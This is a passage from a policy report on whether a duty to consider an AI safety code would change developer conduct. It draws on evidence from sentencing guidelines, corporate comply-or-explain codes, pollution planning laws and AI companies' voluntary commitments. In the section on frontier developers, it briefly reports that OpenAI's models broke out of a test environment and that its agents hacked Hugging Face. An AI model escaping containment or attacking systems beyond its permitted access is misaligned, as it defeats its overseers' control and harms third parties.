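Habit may also help explain why the guidelines kept their influence. By 2005 judges had been applying binding guidelines for almost two decades. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under the binding system, kept less closely to the range than judges appointed earlier. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) also found larger gaps between black and white defendants' sentences among these newer judges, although researchers disagree about whether such gaps grew overall. If habit explains much of the guidelines' influence, that influence should weaken as the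 earlier appointees retire. The evidence on that is mixed. Judges went below the range without a prosecution request in 18.6% of cases in fiscal 2011, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012), and in the same share in fiscal 2025.

Appeals also give judges a reason to stay within the range. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court let appeal courts presume that a sentence within it is reasonable. A judge who sentences outside it has to explain why and runs a greater risk of being overturned. Yang calculated that appeal courts reversed or sent back 36% of the sentencing appeals they decided in 2006 and 26% in 2008, after *Gall*. The Commission cautions that defendants and prosecutors appeal only a small share of sentences, and that appeal courts have not made sentencing as uniform as the Supreme Court expected.

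Many judges also think the guidelines are sensible, at least as a starting point. When the Commission surveyed judges in 2010, 75% preferred the advisory system and 3% wanted the binding one back.

*Booker* is therefore good evidence that people can keep using guidance they no longer have to follow. It is weaker evidence for a bare duty to consider, because American judges must also calculate the recommended sentence, give reasons for departing from it and defend those reasons on appeal. SB 1047's duty to consider guidance carried none of these requirements. An equivalent for AI would require the developer in the outside-testing example to first write down what the code recommended for its model, then explain its departure to someone with the power to reverse the release.

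### England: from "have regard to" to "follow"

Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, courts in England and Wales had to have regard to any relevant sentencing guideline. They also had to give reasons for a sentence outside the range a guideline indicated, so the system was already close to "comply or explain". For offences committed from 6 April 2010, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 required courts to follow the relevant guidelines unless satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. That rule is now in section 59 of the Sentencing Code.

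The duty to "follow" guidelines is looser than the word suggests. Each guideline divides an offence into categories of seriousness, with a sentencing range for each, but the statute requires the judge only to stay within the range for the whole offence. Under the 2011 guideline for assault causing actual bodily harm, that range ran from a fine to three years in prison. A judge could put a case in the wrong category and still comply, so it is unsurprising that well over nine in ten assault sentences fell within the overall range. Judges may also depart from the guidelines in the interests of justice, and they have used this exception. After the riots of August 2011, they gave many looters sentences far above the guidelines, and the Court of Appeal upheld most of those it reviewed that autumn.

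Jose Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre made the best-known measurements of consistency in sentencing. For *Sentence Consistency in England and Wales* (2013), they used a survey in which Crown Court judges recorded the factors they had taken into account in each sentence. They found that courts mostly gave these factors similar weight, although some differences between courts remained.

Their second study, *Enhancing Consistency in Sentencing* (2014), compared assault sentences before and after a new guideline took effect in June 2011. They tested consistency in several ways:

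- They checked how much of the variation in sentence length the legal factors could explain, and found that these explained more under the new guideline.
- They tracked the variation that those factors left unexplained, which fell steadily during 2011.
- They matched cases with identical recorded features and found that sentences within each matched group had moved closer together.

This is careful evidence that sentencing became more consistent, but it does not test the change from "have regard to" to "follow". The survey began in October 2010, six months after the new duty began, so most offenders in both halves of the comparison came under the stricter wording. The guideline itself changed in June 2011, and Pina-Sánchez and Linacre did not even claim that it had caused the improvement.

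The effect of the English switch is hard to isolate because other things changed around the same time. A new body, the Sentencing Council, had replaced its predecessors in April 2010 and redesigned the guidelines as a sequence of steps. The survey may also have had an effect, because judges who have to tick off the factors in every case may pay more attention to them. No study appears to separate the effect of the changed verb from the effects of these other changes. The English switch is consistent with the idea that stronger duties produce more uniform decisions, but it adds little to the evidence from *Booker*.

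A later dispute shows how making guidance binding can provoke political opposition. In 2025 the Sentencing Council planned to tell courts that they should normally obtain a background report before sentencing offenders from certain groups, including ethnic minorities. Ministers and opposition politicians objected that this would treat people unequally before the law, and Parliament quickly passed an Act to prevent it. Politicians have less reason to fight over a document that courts need only consider. A safety code that developers had to follow would probably provoke a similar fight, and the participants would have much more money.

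### Duties that critics judged too weak

From the 1990s, British public bodies, including ministers and councils, had to have regard to the purposes of national parks, such as conserving natural beauty, when they did anything that affected the land. A 2000 law imposed a similar duty for areas of outstanding natural beauty, now called National Landscapes. In 2019 Julian Glover's government-commissioned review of protected landscapes concluded that the duty to have regard was too weak. Since 26 December 2023, the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 has instead required public bodies in England to "seek to further" the purposes of these areas.

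The new verb requires effort towards a result, so a council can no longer comply just by thinking about the landscape. The first judgments, from 2025, suggest that the change matters but does not decide the outcome. In one, the New Forest National Park Authority persuaded the High Court to quash a planning permission that an inspector had granted without properly applying the new duty. In another, the stronger duty did not prohibit development in the High Weald, a National Landscape, and the countryside charity CPRE Kent failed to overturn the government's approval of 165 homes there.

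Some people who want to build dislike the change. In November 2025 a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation recommended returning to the old wording, on the grounds that the new duty added cost and delay to infrastructure projects. This is some evidence that "seek to further" has more effect than "have regard to". But nobody appears to have measured whether public bodies have approved fewer damaging projects or changed project designs more often since 2023.

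The duty on wildlife has a similar history. The Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 required every public authority to have regard to conserving biodiversity, as far as this was consistent with its other functions. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2018 heard that many public bodies barely knew about the duty. The committee judged the wording weak and hard to enforce, and criticised the Act for not requiring authorities to report what they had done.

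The Environment Act 2021 strengthened this duty but kept the word "consider". An authority must consider what it can properly do to conserve and enhance biodiversity, set policies and objectives, and then take the action it thinks appropriate. It had to finish first considering this by January 2024 and must do so again at least every five years. Local authorities must also publish reports. Parliament therefore treated the lack of a deadline, a decision and a report as much of the problem. A duty on AI developers could require all three. But an authority still chooses which action is appropriate, so a reluctant one can set modest objectives and meet them.

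Even the stronger duty of due regard has disappointed some legislators. In 2016 another Lords committee, examining how the Equality Act 2010 affected disabled people, concluded that a public body could show due regard and still make no progress towards equality, despite the rigour that English courts had demanded since *Brown*. The committee wanted Parliament to require bodies to take "all proportionate steps" towards the aims of the duty, but the government declined.

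These verdicts are weaker evidence than the sentencing figures. The Lords committees relied largely on written and oral evidence from charities, councils, regulators and officials. Many of those witnesses wanted stronger protection for wildlife or disabled people, and groups that campaign against bad decisions see more bad decisions than good ones. Nobody compared similar authorities with and without the duty, so the committees could show that many people were dissatisfied, but not how much worse decisions would have been without the duty. The evidence that officials had never heard of the biodiversity duty is more useful, because a duty can hardly change the decisions of people who don't know about it.

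### How far judges resemble AI developers

An AI developer differs from a federal judge in several ways that affect what *Booker* can predict.

Judges are trained to apply rules written by others, and American judges had years of practice with the sentencing guidelines. A developer that starts with a duty merely to consider a code would lack that habit, and would be more like the newer judges who strayed further from the guideline range. Lawmakers who want to build the habit could make parts of a code binding first and relax them later, but they would give up the flexibility they wanted at the outset. Developers have more technical expertise than judges, and sometimes more than the people who write the code, so some of their departures would be improvements, but it would also be harder for an outsider to tell which ones.

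Safety codes contain few numbers like those the guidelines give judges. A recommendation to allow outside evaluators at least twenty business days might work as an anchor, so that a developer in a hurry offers ten days instead of none. A recommendation of "appropriate" security gives developers no starting point. If anchoring explains much of the guidelines' influence, a precise code would change conduct more than a vague one, even if developers only had to consider it.

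Judges also sentence people in open court, give reasons and face appeals from either side. A developer that decides in private to skip a test faces none of these checks unless lawmakers require them. The American figures suggest that their absence would matter, since judges departed from the guidelines more often as appeal courts became more lenient. But developers' decisions would be easier to review. Federal judges sentence more than 60,000 people a year, far too many for appeal courts to examine closely, while a frontier developer makes only a few major releases, so a regulator with a small expert staff could read every explanation.

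A duty to consider could still be more effective for developers than for judges, provided that outsiders learn when a company rejects a recommendation. Companies have to worry about their reputations, whereas federal judges hold office for life, and nobody can dismiss them or cut their pay for ignoring the Commission.

The most important difference is that a developer can profit by departing. The developer in the example gained an earlier release, which may be worth a great deal of money in a competitive market, whereas a judge who goes below the range earns nothing and saves no time. American judges still used their new freedom as soon as they had it. A developer with money at stake is likely to depart more often than they did, and most often from the recommendations that are expensive to follow, which may well be the ones that matter most for safety.

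## Experiments and company studies on explaining, planning and disclosing

People who have to justify a decision sometimes think harder about it and sometimes only look harder for excuses. Companies that must explain or disclose something often meet the duty with standard phrases. The best result comes from American factories required to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, which cut their releases more than comparable factories with no such requirement.

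### People who expect to justify a decision

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments to find out when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares how people reached it and has a legitimate reason to ask.

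In a 1989 experiment on political opinions, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that the effect of having to explain oneself depended on whether people knew the listener's politics and whether they had already stated a view. Participants who expected to explain themselves to someone whose politics they didn't know considered several sides of each question. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted towards the listener's views. Those who learned only after stating a view that they would have to justify it put their effort into defending it.

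The head of safety who rejected the outside test for biological risks probably had both the wrong audience and the wrong timing. She knew that her chief executive wanted the launch, and the company may well have fixed the date before she opened the code. Lawmakers could improve the timing by requiring developers to consider the code before training a model, when there is no launch to defend. They could also change the audience by requiring developers to explain themselves to a regulator who supports the code, which would put developers under pressure to agree with it. A developer might conform without thinking, but an outsider would still test the model.

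Managers respond to the audience they feel answerable to. In *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them to rely on information that was acceptable to the colleagues and clients they had to satisfy, rather than on the most objectively accurate information.

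A second line of experiments compares process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where they must answer for whether it turned out well. A duty to consider is a form of process accountability. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes psychological research that emphasises the benefits of process accountability, but also points out blind spots in that research.

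Most experiments are short, but Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran theirs for ten months, in a tournament where volunteers forecast world events. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups. One group was not held accountable, one was accountable for its process, one for its accuracy and one for both. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and revise their answers as the news changed. The researchers scored the process group partly on behaviour that had predicted accuracy in the past and partly on their own assessment of its reasoning. Each month they told the process group's members how their scores compared with those of other forecasters.

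The accountable forecasters outperformed the others. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process, and the gap widened over time. However, the process group shared knowledge that was more useful to other people.

This is encouraging only for a demanding version of a duty to consider. The process group had its reasoning graded every month against habits known to work, and no regulator can yet grade a developer's reasoning about biological risk in that way. Outcome accountability is also harder to apply to severe risks. Most forecasting questions are settled within months, but a developer that skips a test will usually see no disaster and learn nothing about whether the decision was sound.

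Requiring an explanation can also make no difference. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen asked participants in two experiments to justify how they had made their judgments on randomly selected trials. The researchers expected this to shift people from recalling similar past cases towards weighing the information by a rule, which would make them more accurate in one task and less accurate in the other. Having to justify their judgments changed neither the participants' strategy nor their accuracy.

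Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied a different trade-off, between following rules too closely and straying too far from them when conditions keep changing. Process accountability encouraged people to conform too much, and outcome accountability encouraged them to deviate too much. A legislature that wants developers to follow a code unless they have good reasons not to might accept some excessive conformity, but this would do more harm as the code went out of date.

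Tetlock and Mellers's *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) describes how accountability can go wrong in an organisation that deals with rare dangers. Politicians blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm, and the agencies learn to favour "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". They propose agreeing on measures of accuracy that both politicians and agencies will trust. Their *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011) lists other features of an audience that could matter, such as its tolerance of dissent and how strongly it reacts to failure.

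All these experiments measured how well people judged, and none measured whether an organisation then acted differently. Studies of companies come closer to that.

### Comply or explain in British boardrooms

Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code on how to run their boards or explain why they do not. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found increasing compliance, but companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard explanations.

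In their 2005 discussion paper, they checked each company's annual reports against eight provisions, such as having a senior independent director to whom shareholders could take concerns. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% by 2004. Compliance rose most, from 35% to 80%, for a provision that limited directors' notice periods to one year, so that a company would not have to pay a sacked director for longer.

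These were changes in conduct, because the companies appointed different directors and signed shorter contracts. It is less certain that the code caused them, because all the companies in the study were subject to the code, so there was no comparison group. The Enron and WorldCom scandals of 2001 and 2002 also increased the pressure on boards everywhere. However, compliance rose most on the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code, which is some evidence that the code had an effect.

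The explanations were much worse. Companies gave no reason at all for 17% of their departures, although the code required one. Arcot and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it contained specific facts about the company that a reader could check, whether or not the reasoning was persuasive. GlaxoSmithKline met this test by explaining that giving its executives two years' notice helped to protect its intellectual property. Reuters did not, because it said only that its board considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present". For a typical provision, about ten companies in a hundred departed from the code in any year. Of those ten, two gave no explanation, six gave one that did not meet this test and two gave a good one.

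Companies seldom improved a poor explanation, and most repeated it each year until they switched to full compliance. Companies that stopped complying usually gave no reason, and only one in the sample gave a specific reason that was not merely temporary. If companies had been using the code's flexibility to suit their circumstances, more of them should have given specific reasons.

Shareholders were supposed to enforce the system, but Arcot and colleagues found that they paid little attention to explanations. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions for years and explained the departures badly or not at all. Investors apparently did not object while the company prospered. Its takeover of Safeway in 2004 led to a series of profit warnings. Investors then pressed for change, and Morrisons appointed its first five non-executive directors within about six months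 in 2005.

Shares in companies that departed from the code with a poor explanation, or none, earned at least 12 percentage points a year less than shares in the other companies, after adjustment for company size and valuation. Companies that departed with a good explanation performed about as well as those that complied. The true gap may be smaller, because the calculation did not account for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Still, the result suggests that a poor explanation can be a sign of poor management, which would make it useful to a safety regulator even if the explanation itself changed nothing.

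The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the code, has found much the same mixture since. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that 94% of companies complied with all the provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) counts 73 companies that reported any departure in its 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, the last from a sample of 100. Part of the fall is probably due to one provision on executives' pensions, which many companies used to reject but only three rejected in 2025.

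Under one of the provisions, which resembles the recommendation on outside testing, boards should have an outsider help review their performance at least every three years. In 2025 eight of the 100 companies explained that they had done something else. The FRC paraphrases a weak explanation, in which a company said that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough to produce honest feedback. A better explanation would give the date of the last external review, why there was none this year, what the company did instead, what it found and when the next external review will take place. A regulator could ask an AI developer for almost the same information. The other 92 companies reported no departure, which is a good sign for recommendations of this kind, although a board review costs little and does not delay a product.

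The number of departures rose again in the latest review, from 25 to 39. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) interprets the rise as companies actively using the code's flexibility. The rise does not show that boards behaved worse, because this was the first review under a revised code and it paid special attention to smaller companies, which depart slightly more often. The quality of explanations was still inconsistent. Reports also too often described what a board had "reviewed, discussed or decided" without explaining what had changed as a result, and a duty to consider encourages the same kind of reporting.

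Investors' habits do not seem to have changed much either. In March, the FRC (2026) published guidance to persuade investors and their advisers that a well-reasoned departure from the code is not a governance failure. Two decades earlier, Arcot and colleagues had quoted a company chairman who complained that shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box. If outsiders only count departures, a company gains little from a thoughtful explanation, and "comply or explain" works more like a mild duty to comply.

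### Statements about stakeholders and slavery

Large British companies must also publish a yearly statement of how their directors had regard to the matters listed in section 172 of the Companies Act. These statements are the closest thing to a public record of how private companies carry out a duty to consider. In 2025 the FRC examined the sections of annual reports on engagement with employees, suppliers and other stakeholders, where much of this material appears. It found boilerplate, repetition and generic claims in many of them, and gave "People are central to our success" as an example of what to cut.

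These reviews assess how well companies write about their decisions. A board may think hard about its suppliers but describe that thinking badly, or give them no thought and publish a well-written statement. No study appears to compare the decisions of similar companies with and without a duty to publish a statement, so we cannot tell from the reviews whether the duty affects decisions. They do show that a regulator that reads only the statements will often learn very little.

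Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 goes further in separating disclosure from action. A business that operates in the United Kingdom and has a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. But a company can also comply fully by stating that it has taken no steps.

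Many companies did not do even that. A government-commissioned review led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reported in 2019 that an estimated 40% of the companies covered were not complying. Larger and more visible companies did better. When the FRC, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner and Lancaster University examined 100 listed companies in 2022, about one in ten had no statement. The only formal sanction is a court order, which the government must request and had never requested by the time of these reviews.

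The 2019 review and a later House of Lords committee both examined what the duty to disclose could do without a duty to act, and both favoured stronger requirements. The review recommended abolishing companies' option to report that they had taken no steps. In October 2024 the committee concluded that Britain had fallen behind countries with stricter laws. It wanted large companies to be required to investigate their supply chains and act on what they found, with penalties for failing to do so.

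Defenders of the law can point out that few companies seem to admit they did nothing. Some presumably took a first step, such as writing to their suppliers, to avoid publishing that admission, which is how a duty to disclose is supposed to work. But a company can also avoid it by publishing a page about its values, and nearly all the research on section 54 counts statements or grades their contents. Forced labour is hidden and often several suppliers away from the company that reports on it, so nobody knows whether these statements have reduced it.

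### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s several American states tried a duty closer to considering a safety code. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plan. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe this approach as directing companies to plan for a public goal while leaving them free to choose how to reach it.

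Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether state laws that gave plants a duty to plan were effective. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, she compared changes in the fourteen states that had adopted such laws with changes in the other states over the same years. Plants with a duty to plan had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce their use of a chemical, which is harder to fake by filling in a form differently.

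In an earlier version of the study, the extra reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Coglianese's later reviews of the field describe a fall of roughly 30% that lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution prevention programmes had a smaller effect, cutting releases by 11–15%.

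This is the best evidence that a duty to think about a risk can change what companies do, because it measures conduct and has a comparison group. But states that cared more about pollution were probably more likely to pass these laws, and they may also have pressed their factories in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Some of the reported reductions may therefore not have happened.

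The planning laws also operated alongside a federal law of 1986, which already required plants across the country to publish how much of each listed chemical they released. Reported releases fell by 46% in 11 years. The comparison plants had to publish these figures too, so Bennear measured what planning added to disclosure. Her results don't show that planning would have worked in secret. A developer that considers a safety code privately would be in the position of a factory that had to write a plan but never had to disclose its releases.

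Coglianese and Nash's explanation for the success is that reducing waste can save a factory money, but managers may not think finding the savings is worth the time. A law that requires them to plan makes them search. Once they find a change that helps both the environment and their profits, they have good reason to make it. But many of the researchers and officials at the conference Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments or change their business strategy.

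That explanation would also account for the effect fading, since a factory can run out of cheap improvements. For AI developers, it implies that a duty to consider a code would lead to some inexpensive changes they had neglected, such as better records of who has access to an unreleased model. It gives much less reason to expect a developer to accept an outside test that delays a valuable release. Frontier developers, with their own safety researchers, may also have fewer overlooked improvements than a metal-plating shop.

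Other programmes aimed at companies' internal management had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash report three more studies:

- Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 factories. Some had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Their managers reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills than managers of factories without such systems, but no difference on other measures.
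- Jason Scott Johnston examined a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers. About 300 companies joined and their pollution fell, but many of the improvements came before the programme began.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. Water quality improved significantly, and they gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement actions that accompanied the campaign.

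The metal finishers' case shows that a count of good practices among companies that have signed a code can overstate the code's effect, because companies that are already improving are the most likely to sign.

### Design changes around the Children's Code

The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, is the British code most like a safety code for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published it in 2020 and gave companies until 2 September 2021 to adapt. It contains 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, such as high privacy settings by default. The regulator takes the code into account when it enforces data protection law, which carries large fines.

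Several large platforms changed their products shortly before the deadline. Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private by default. YouTube turned off autoplay for users aged 13 to 17 and made their uploads private unless they chose otherwise. TikTok stopped sending younger teenagers notifications late in the evening.

Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted such changes for a 2024 study published by the research centre Digital Futures for Children. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced 128 changes to children's safety and privacy since 2017, with a peak of 42 in 2021. A default setting affects every child who never opens the settings menu, so the companies had changed their conduct and not only their paperwork. However, the count relied largely on company announcements and gave a minor new tool the same weight as a new default for millions of accounts.

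The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but the companies had other reasons to act. Parliament was considering a draft Online Safety Bill, European law was changing and American senators were pressing the same firms about children. The platforms also introduced many of the changes worldwide, which left researchers with no unaffected group for comparison. No one can say how many of the 42 changes would have happened without the code.

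Even if the code caused most of them, they would not be evidence that a duty merely to consider a code works. The Children's Code gave companies specific instructions, such as switching location tracking off by default. The regulator could fine them, and it could check many of the results by opening an account.

### Procedures that courts mistake for compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career explaining why companies respond to vague laws with procedures. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but did not define it precisely or tell employers how to avoid it.

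In her account, employers needed to show that they were obeying an unclear law, so they created things that looked like compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company and described them as the best protection against lawsuits. Some reduced discrimination, but others were mostly symbolic, displaying a commitment to the law while leaving pay, hiring and promotion unchanged. Once most large employers had them, judges began to see them as what a responsible employer does. Eventually some judges accepted the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked, and so companies helped define the law that was supposed to control them.

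Edelman and her colleagues tested the last steps in 2011 with a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' procedures in this way. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power and when they had to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe directly.

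The Supreme Court gave such procedures formal weight in two 1998 sexual harassment cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A written policy with a complaint procedure helps prove that the employer took reasonable care. The rule gives employers much more reason to set up a complaint procedure than to find out whether employees trust it.

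AI safety has the features that Edelman thought would lead to symbolic compliance: vague terms, decisions that outsiders cannot easily see, and judges who know little about the subject. A developer under a duty to consider a safety code could appoint a safety code committee, give it a charter and have it meet before every release. If other developers did the same, a court might come to treat such a committee as proof of proper consideration, even if it had never delayed a release.

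Procedures can change outcomes, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces with the number of women and black employees who became managers there between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers had little effect. The clearest gains followed programmes that made particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff. Because the study measured who got the jobs, its results can distinguish procedures that worked from those that only looked good. They suggest that the committee in the example could matter if its members were responsible for a result, such as the share of releases that outsiders had tested.

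### Why some duties changed conduct

The studies of companies differ in what they measured and in what an outsider could check.

| Duty | What researchers measured | What an outsider could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board code, comply or explain | Conduct and paperwork | Who sits on the board, length of contracts | More compliance, mostly poor explanations |
| Section 172 statements | Paperwork | The text of the statement | Frequent boilerplate |
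| Modern slavery statements | Paperwork | Whether a statement exists | An estimated 40% not complying in 2019 |
| Pollution planning | Conduct, as plants reported it | Weight of each chemical released | Larger cuts, which faded after about six years |
| Children's Code | Announced design changes | Default settings | A peak in 2021, cause uncertain |

Conduct showed signs of change where the duties covered things outsiders could see and compare, such as the pounds of a chemical released or the length of a contract. Where companies only had to describe their efforts, readers could not tell whether a well-described effort was a good one. This pattern could be partly an illusion, because researchers can detect change only in things they can measure, and slavery statements may have done some good that nobody has found a way to measure.

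The duties also worked only when someone reacted to whether companies complied. Regulators could fine a platform that ignored the Children's Code, and shareholders noticed whether a company complied with the board code, even though they skipped the explanations. The government never went to court over a missing slavery statement, and many companies did not publish one.

Outside testing is easier to check than most safety practices. A regulator could ask whether an independent organisation tested the model, for how many days and with what access, and the tester could confirm the answers. A duty to publish those facts would be more like the rules on board appointments than the duty to publish a slavery statement. A duty to describe the company's general approach to biological risk would probably produce statements as generic as "People are central to our success".

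These results are limited evidence of what companies would do when a change is expensive. Appointing a director, turning off autoplay for teenagers and fixing a wasteful process cost a large company little, and fixing the process can save it money. In none of the studies did a duty to explain or plan lead companies to give up something as valuable as an early release in a race with competitors.

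## How frontier developers have treated safety codes so far

Frontier developers have signed most of the codes that Western governments offered them and published most of the documents they promised. They have been less reliable about commitments that could delay a model, and by mid-2026 four leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI halted some of its most valuable work in 2026, but only after its models had broken out of a test environment.

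These companies made promises they could freely abandon and were subject to laws somewhat stronger than a duty merely to consider a safety code. None of them was subject to that duty alone.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

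In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

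The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk the White House named, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

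Security for model weights scored worst. Eleven companies got zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit with eleven zeros and no perfect scores.)

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

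The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the early signatories' existing business practices. Similarly, the metal finishers who joined a voluntary pollution programme were already improving, so in both cases good performance may not be a result of signing up.

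In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not, including Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai), and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published other kinds of document.

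METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. All describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover security for model weights. But only nine give conditions for halting a deployment and only eight for halting development, although stopping was the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. Tests for danger can make a model look safer than it is unless the company tries to draw out the model's full capabilities, which companies say they will do in seven of the frameworks.

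Companies also published safety documents late. In February 2025 xAI released a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and it released a more complete version six months after its deadline. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

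### What scores leave out

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material, survey answers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of much more capable models.

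The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and some of its reviewers run campaign groups. Their low grades partly reflect a view of how safe companies should be. The grades are better evidence of how companies compare than of whether any company met a particular code.

Scores based on public documents can be too low or too high. A company that protects its model weights well may not say so, since a detailed description could help a thief, and Wang and colleagues would have given it no points for that protection. A company can also earn points for a policy that its staff ignore. Because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, each company had some control over its own score.

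eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it ran broad tests and used varied outside testers. Its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, after the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. One incident does not refute the ranking, and even the top grade was only a C+, but a reader of the public documents would not have predicted the hack.

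Neither study measured what a code changed. To do that, researchers would need to know what each company would have done without the code. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report this when they make such commitments in future.

### What companies published under SB 53

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) released its current framework for the law on 28 May, although its older Preparedness Framework had been public since 2023. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

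Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. Anthropic similarly keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog the Midas Project, objects that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary one and attaches no binding safeguards to the risk levels it defines. The Midas Project has also complained about OpenAI's missing risk assessments.

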